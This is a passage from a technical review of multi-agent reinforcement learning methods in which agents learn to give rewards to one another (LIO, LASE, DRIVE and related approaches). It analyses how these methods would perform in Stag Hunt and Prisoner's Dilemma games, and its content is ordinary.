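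Tewolde and colleagues also tested a Stag Hunt, in which GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to choose the better equilibrium. Every mechanism except contracts solved the problem for GPT-4o and Qwen. This is surprising, because in theory a two-player Stag Hunt is one of the easiest games to fix with a promise. They suggest that contracts may be too complicated for less capable models to reason about. Newer models may find contracts easier, but even if they understand them, it remains an equilibrium under these rules for everyone to reject the contract and play as before.

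The experiment also doesn't test the main danger Jackson and Wilkie identified. The models voted on a single contract and could refuse it, so none of them could cancel another's promise or commit itself to going straight in a game like Chicken. A test of unilateral promises would show whether language models use them to help the group or to exploit one another.

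## Learning what to give, and to whom

The payments in the last section came from users, or from players who could read the rules of the game. Learning agents might also find out for themselves whom to pay and how much. Ordinary reinforcement learning is poorly suited to this, because a gift lowers the giver's reward immediately and can benefit the giver only after the recipient has learnt from it.

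### The timing problem

A reinforcement learner adds up its reward over an episode and repeats the actions that went with high totals. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) points out that a gift changes the recipient's behaviour only after many learning updates, which usually take many episodes. The giver therefore loses reward in the episode when it gives, but receives little or none of the benefit in that episode.

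The mismatch can be large in the medium-risk Stag Hunt. (The Stag Hunt calculations in this section are new.) Suppose two agents each hunt half the time, and one adds 0.1 to what it pays its partner for hunting. The partner hunts in half the rounds, so the extra payment costs an average of 0.05 per round. In the simple gradient model with a step size of 0.001, one round of the extra payment makes the partner 0.0001 more likely to hunt. The partner's hunting is worth 8 to the payer when the payer also hunts and nothing when the payer forages, so the payer gains an average of 0.0004 per round. Even if the change in the partner lasted, the payer would need 125 rounds to recover the cost of one round of the extra payment.

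*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* reports that ordinary learners stopped giving zero-sum gifts in a repeated, low-risk Stag Hunt. They also never learnt to hunt after seeing their partner hunt. The agents were Q-learners that used simulated quantum circuits in place of neural networks. They played 2,000 episodes of 50 rounds with each of 15 random seeds, and could give away a reward of 1 in any round. Agents that gave from a fixed budget, without reducing their own reward, had partial success. The agents could see each other's last action but not each other's gifts, so they couldn't respond directly to a gift.

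Ordinary learners respond to payments that someone else has arranged. In *History Matters* (2026), two independent Q-learners take turns deciding whether to help the other at a small loss to themselves. Neither ever helped when it learnt only from its own reward, but both helped once the researchers added money transfers to the game.

### Learning to Incentivize Others

In Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), a method by Yang and colleagues, the giver calculates how its gifts will change what the recipient learns. Each agent has an ordinary policy for choosing actions and a separate incentive function for choosing gifts. The incentive function is a neural network that takes the agent's observation and the other agents' actions as input, and outputs a reward for each other agent between zero and a fixed maximum.

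Training repeats four steps:

1. The agents play an episode with their current policies and incentive functions.
2. Each agent updates its policy in the usual way, to increase its reward from the game plus the gifts it receives.
3. The agents play another episode with their new policies.
4. Each agent adjusts its incentive function to increase its own reward from the game in that new episode.

The fourth step needs the gradient of the giver's reward with respect to its gifts. Let η stand for the parameters of the giver's incentive function, θ for the recipient's policy before the update and θ′ for its policy afterwards. The recipient's update is

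θ′ = θ + β f(η),

where β is its learning rate and f is the direction of the update, which depends on the gifts. If J is the giver's reward in the new episode, the chain rule gives

dJ/dη = (dθ′/dη) × (dJ/dθ′).

The factor dθ′/dη measures how a slightly larger gift would have changed what the recipient learnt, and dJ/dθ′ measures how that change affects the giver. With several recipients, the giver multiplies the two factors for each recipient and adds up the results.

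In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Yang and colleagues analyse, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. A player always gains 1 by defecting, so the recipient becomes more cooperative whenever its payment for cooperating exceeds its payment for defecting by more than 1. The giver always gets 2 more when the recipient cooperates, so the gradient keeps raising the payment for cooperation and lowering the payment for defection. Yang and colleagues prove that two LIO agents converge to mutual cooperation, though the proof leaves out what the giver loses by giving.

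In the medium-risk Stag Hunt, the same gradient is much weaker for agents that forage. If the giver hunts with probability p, its partner's hunting is worth 8p to the giver, which is 4 if the giver hunts half the time but only 0.4 if it hunts 5% of the time. An agent that almost always forages would have to give reward to its partner first and start hunting later, but LIO can't find that plan because its gradient treats the giver's own policy as fixed.

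LIO would also find only the more expensive kind of payment. Its incentive function takes the recipient's action as input, but not the giver's own current action. In a one-shot game, it can therefore learn to pay a bonus for hunting but not to promise compensation, which would depend on the giver's action. The bonus has to exceed 7 to attract a partner while the giver still forages. Yang and colleagues cap gifts at 2 or 3, which is enough for the games they test, but those don't include a Stag Hunt.

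### Who pays for the gifts?

LIO deducts gifts from the giver's reward when it trains the incentive function, but not when it trains the policy. The deduction, made in the fourth step, is α times the total gifts, where α is a weight that the designer chooses. Yang and colleagues argue that the policy shouldn't be trained on this deduction because the policy doesn't determine the gifts. In a one-shot game, including the deduction would make no difference to the policy, because the gift doesn't depend on the giver's own action and deducting it would lower every action's payoff equally.

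The choice of α matters far more. Yang and colleagues report that if α is too large, gifts fall to zero before any agent has learnt what effect they have, while with no cost agents may give wastefully. They found that values of 0.001 and 0.0001 worked well. The calculation above suggests why α has to be so small. For a learner that looks only one update ahead, the cost is 125 times the benefit, so it will increase the payment only if α is below 1/125, or 0.008. For the Escape Room, described below, Yang and colleagues set α to 1 but made the incentive function learn from the cost at a tenth of the usual rate. They set α to zero in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments.

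LIO is therefore not strictly zero-sum, because the recipient learns from the whole gift but no part of the giver learns from an equal loss. Gemp and colleagues object that LIO creates extra reward without explaining where it comes from. Deducting the whole gift from the reward the giver learns from would answer the objection but bring back the timing problem, unless the giver also counted benefits over many later episodes. Yang and colleagues suggest calculating the gradient through several of the recipient's updates instead of one.

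### The Escape Room

Yang and colleagues designed the Escape Room to test whether agents can learn to reward others for helping. Each agent can stand at the start, at a lever or at a door. An agent that goes through the door gets 10, but the door opens only if enough other agents pull the lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. Any agent that moves also loses 1 if too few agents are at the lever. With two agents, one has to pull the lever, so the best total is 10 − 1 = 9. With three, two have to pull it, so the best total is 10 − 2 = 8.

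Over 20 runs of each version, LIO agents came close to totals of 9 and 8. Ordinary policy-gradient agents that could not give rewards either stayed at the start or went straight for the door, and their total was negative. Other policy-gradient agents could give rewards as an extra action, either a fixed amount or one they chose. They sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. Results also varied widely for agents that could give rewards and used LOLA, an older method in which an agent anticipates its partner's next learning step.

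The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the agents with an extra action had the full value of each gift deducted from their own reward and LIO agents didn't. Some of LIO's advantage may come from this smaller deduction. Running the baseline with the same deduction as LIO would show how much.

A second experiment isolates the timing problem better. In it, only one agent can use the door and only the other can pull the lever, so the roles of giver and recipient are fixed. Yang and colleagues built a giver that uses ordinary reinforcement learning on a slower schedule. It keeps its behaviour fixed over many of the recipient's episodes, then learns from how much it earns in test episodes at the end. This giver gradually improved the total, while a giver that learnt on the normal schedule failed. An ordinary reinforcement learner can therefore learn to give if its horizon is long enough to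 include the benefit. But this method was slower than LIO, works only when one agent gives and the other receives, and needs a recipient that learns quickly.

LIO works better when the giver waits for the recipient to learn. When Yang and colleagues used the same episode to update both the recipient and the giver, the giver earned less and gave away more than it needed to.

### When only one agent can give

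Two LIO agents cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma because each pays the other. When Yang and colleagues paired an LIO agent with an ordinary policy-gradient learner, the LIO agent paid its partner to cooperate and then defected. Their combined reward was close to −3, compared with −2 for mutual cooperation and −4 for mutual defection.

The ordinary learner gets −3 from the game, so a payment of just over 1 would leave it slightly better off than mutual defection. If the payment were fully deducted from the LIO agent's reward, that agent would end up with almost −1. Nearly all the gain would go to the giver, as it did when a single user set the payments in the previous section. In these experiments, though, the giver's objective didn't count the payment.

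The recipient can do even worse. In the Escape Room with fixed roles, the pair's total reward came close to 9, but the agent at the lever averaged a negative reward, when it could have had 0 by staying where it was. Yang and colleagues explain that early payments made the agent likely to pull the lever, and that it then explored less and kept pulling even when the payments no longer covered the penalty.

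A Stag Hunt gives the payer less opportunity for this. Once the partner reliably hunts stag, the payer does best to hunt stag too, and neither then has a reason to stop when the payments end. The partner can still lose heavily if it starts hunting stag before the payer does and the bonus doesn't cover the loss.

### A baseline that didn't stay weak

Yang and colleagues' most complex test is a small version of Clean Up, the game in which apples grow only if someone cleans the river. In five runs on each of two maps, one LIO agent in each pair cleaned while the other collected nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The pairs earned almost as much as a single learner that controlled both agents and maximised their total reward. Ordinary actor-critic agents, which learn a policy along with an estimate of future reward, also learnt to clean but then competed for the apples.

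Gemp and colleagues found the opposite for ordinary agents. Advantage actor-critic, a standard learner of the same general type, reached the highest possible total on the restricted version of the game without any gifts. D3C, their method for learning shares, came close to the same level, so they concluded that this version of the game doesn't distinguish D3C from LIO. They couldn't run LIO directly because their software kept agents separate, and LIO needs access to other agents' policies.

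This means that Yang and colleagues' Clean Up results can't establish that gifts were necessary, though it doesn't show that they made a mistake, because the two teams used different implementations. The Escape Room is better evidence, because an agent that cares only about its own reward has no reason to pull the lever unless another agent rewards it for doing so.

The Clean Up runs also show that a learnt incentive function can be fragile. Yang and colleagues tested one agent's function on scripted partners at different stages of training. Up to episode 35,000, it rewarded cleaning waste much more than firing the cleaning beam and missing. After episode 40,000, it also rewarded misses. By then the agent's real partner nearly always hit the waste, so training had probably erased the distinction. More exploration would keep misses in the training data, but in a Stag Hunt it also makes hunting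 riskier.

### Shares based on influence

In LASE, the zero-sum sharing method from *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games*, each agent gives larger shares of its reward to the agents whose actions helped it more.

To set the share for agent j, the giver first estimates its own long-run reward given what everyone did. It then estimates what it would have expected if j had acted as j usually does, with everyone else's actions unchanged. The share is

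(value of what j did − expected value of j's usual behaviour) / [(n − 1)(best value − worst value)],

where n is the number of agents, and the best and worst values are for the different actions that j could have taken. If the result is negative, the agent gives nothing. Agents can't always see what others see, so each one trains a network to guess the others' observations and predict their behaviour.

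LASE avoids the timing problem by using a formula to set the gift, so the agent doesn't learn whether giving benefits it. The policy learns to act under that formula. This makes LASE easier to train than LIO, but it also means the agent keeps giving even when it would be better off keeping the reward.

#### What it does in a Stag Hunt

In the medium-risk Stag Hunt, suppose a hunter expects its partner to hunt with probability q, and the partner does hunt. The hunter gets 2, which is 8(1 − q) more than the 2q − 6(1 − q) it expected. The gap between the best and worst values is 8, so the hunter gives away a fraction 1 − q of its reward. It gives half if it thought hunting and foraging equally likely and nothing if it was certain that its partner would hunt, so gifts disappear as joint hunting becomes reliable.

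But a forager always gets 1, so a partner who hunts alone has no influence on the forager's reward and receives no gift from it. The formula moves no reward in the case that makes hunting risky. When two identical agents both hunt, their gifts cancel. The hunting threshold for such a pair therefore stays at 7/8.

LASE can help in Stag Hunts where a forager does better if its partner hunts. In the games the paper analyses, each player gets 1 if both hunt and 0 if both forage. If only one hunts, the forager gets T, between 0 and 1, and the hunter gets S, between −1 and 0. The paper reports that LASE agents converge to full cooperation in these games.

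Its own update rule gives a less favourable answer. For two identical agents that hunt with probability p and predict each other correctly, the rule changes p at a rate proportional to

(S + T) + p(1 − S − 2T).

When p is close to zero, this is roughly S + T. If a lone hunter loses more than the forager gains, the sum is negative, and a pair that rarely hunts will stop hunting altogether. With T = 0.5 and S = −0.8, for example, the pair has to start with a hunting probability above 37.5% to reach joint hunting, compared with 61.5% without gifts. LASE makes joint hunting easier to reach in this game, but the pair can still end up never hunting. On the same scale, S would be −3, −7 and −11 in the low-, medium- and high-risk games, far outside the range tested in the paper.

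The paper also trains four agents in a Stag Hunt on a grid, with 30 steps per episode. A hare gives a reward of 1 to the agent that catches it, and a stag gives 10, shared among the two or more agents that hunt it. Agents leave the map after one successful hunt. Over five training runs, LASE agents came close to the best total of 20, which requires catching both stags. Their average gift weight was 0.072, the lowest of the four grid games. LIO did poorly in all four games, which the paper attributes partly to having to set the size of its gifts by hand.

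This game is much safer than any of Wang and colleagues' Stag Hunts. Two agents that hunt a stag get 5 each, and an agent that waits alone for help loses only time. Ignoring the lost time, hunting stag is worthwhile if a partner joins at least one time in five. Agents trained to maximise the group's total did worse than LASE here because they put off hunting for too long. They delayed because an agent that caught something left the map and missed the reward from later hunts, not because hunting was risky.

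LASE is more convincing on whom to pay. In Clean Up, a LASE agent gave larger shares to a scripted partner that cleaned than to one that only collected apples. When one LASE agent trained with three ordinary learners, it got one of them to clean, so all the others could collect apples. An agent that maximised the group's reward produced a similar total, but did all the cleaning itself and earned nothing.

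### Gifts that recipients can't see

Learning to give can be hard even when the giver loses nothing by it. In *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Malenfant and Richards (2025) study gifts of this kind that the recipient can't recognise. Two agents share one key, and each has a door to unlock for a small reward of its own. If both doors open, both agents get a larger reward. The agent that uses the key first has to drop it so that the other can pick it up. An agent that finds the key can't tell whether its partner left it there.

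The gift here is a key rather than a transfer of reward. Both agents gain when one drops the key after using it, so their interests don't conflict. Even so, every algorithm in the basic test did worse than random behaviour at opening both doors. The test covered independent learners and several methods designed for teams, with ten random seeds each. Agents trained with several of the team methods stopped dropping the key altogether. Telling agents whether they held the key and whether their own door was open didn't help.

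A record of their own last action, combined with a network that could remember earlier steps, let ordinary policy-gradient agents connect dropping the key with the later reward. They then beat random behaviour by a wide margin, while the more specialised methods still failed. Success varied a lot between runs until Malenfant and Richards added a correction to the gradient, because the shared reward depends on a partner who is also learning. The most stable version estimated this correction from the agent's own policy without access to the partner's, but it requires knowing which part of the reward is shared. Two versions of LOLA had similar median success rates but were less stable.

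A memory like this would solve only part of the problem for gifts of reward. Dropping the key and opening both doors happen in the same episode, so a record of that episode connects them. A gift of reward often benefits the giver only in later episodes, after the recipient's policy has changed. The giver would need a record of how the recipient changed over training, or a model that predicts those changes.

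### Newer approaches

LIO's learnt gifts also depend on the size of the rewards in the game. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that LIO agents cooperated in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the original payoffs but did much worse after the researchers rescaled them, although rescaling doesn't change which action is better. Across 20 runs per setting, changing rewards during training also reduced LIO's cooperation in most of the paper's other games. A gift that was large enough before the change could be too small afterwards.

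DRIVE, an alternative from Altmann and colleagues, bases payments on the difference between agents' rewards. An agent whose latest result is at least as good as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour compares this with its own average reward and sends back the difference, and both agents adjust their rewards by that amount. With two agents, one gains what the other loses. In the case they analyse, where one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator, the adjustment swaps the two agents' payoffs, so the defector gets the cooperator's low payoff and cooperation becomes the better action whatever the partner does.

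They tested only games with the incentives of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the same swap would be useful in a Stag Hunt. In the medium-risk game, a lone hunter would get 1 and the forager −6, which amounts to a compensation payment of 7, the break-even amount. If the partner hunts, hunting gives 2 and foraging −6. Agents would arrive at the right payment from their own rewards, without anyone setting it. Early in training, though, each agent's average reward would reflect a mixture of outcomes, so the transfers could differ considerably from a clean swap.

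Other recent methods influence a partner without a transfer between the agents. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) trains agents to raise a partner's return after the partner helps them and lower it after the partner harms them. The agents do this through their ordinary actions and need no model of how the partner learns.

In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026), each agent estimates its partner's reward by predicting how the partner will respond to its action, then applying its own value estimates with the roles reversed. The agent adds this estimate to its own value to get a cooperative policy, or subtracts it to get a punishing one, and switches between the two policies depending on how its partner behaves.

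In a symmetric Stag Hunt, giving equal weight to the two values would have much the same effect as half shares, and would lower the medium-risk threshold to about 0.44. No reward changes hands, so the agent doesn't lose reward to gifts while it waits for its partner to learn. Morri and colleagues report that one such agent can lead ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise defect, and their tests include a repeated Stag Hunt. The method is limited to two players with the same actions and similar incentives, so it suits the two-player Stag Hunt but can't be used in many other games.

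### What the giver has to know

| Method | Transfer between two agents | What an agent has to know |
|---|---|---|
| LIO | Creates extra reward | Others' policies and how they learn, or enough data to model both |
| LASE | Zero-sum | Others' actions |
| DRIVE | Zero-sum | Neighbours' rewards, reported truthfully |
| Morri and colleagues' method | None | The partner's actions, and that both play a similar game |

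LIO makes the strongest assumptions. In its basic form, a giver can see the recipient's policy and calculate its learning update exactly. Yang and colleagues also built a decentralised version, in which each agent fits a model of the others from their behaviour. It solved both versions of the Escape Room, though more slowly. Unlike an independent learner, an agent in this version still needs the others' observations, actions and individual rewards, and must assume that they learn by policy gradient.

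In a Stag Hunt, an agent that knows the payoffs can work out the necessary compensation without knowing how its partner learns, as long as the partner eventually avoids dominated actions. Yang and colleagues' claim that an agent needs to know how its partner learns to give sensible incentives is therefore too strong for this game. Modelling the partner's learning is most useful when the payoffs are unknown or when the right payment changes from one situation to another.

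DRIVE needs less information but depends on agents reporting honestly. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false reports could penalise agents unfairly and undermine cooperation. A defector can also avoid the transfer for a while by staying silent. They argue that silence brings no stable advantage, because the agent also gives up the benefits of the exchange. In a one-shot Stag Hunt, however, a forager who expects to owe 7 has a reason not to report, so the training environment would have to enforce the exchange.

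Recipients in LIO and LASE cannot refuse a gift, and both papers leave open what would happen if they could. A recipient has no reason to refuse an unconditional gift. But if a payment steers it towards an action that mainly benefits the giver, it might hold out for a larger share, as in the contracts that need everyone's consent. To do that, it would have to foresee where a series of attractive payments was leading. The lever-puller in the Escape Room accepted payments that were worth taking at first, and by the time they became too small, it had almost stopped trying other actions.
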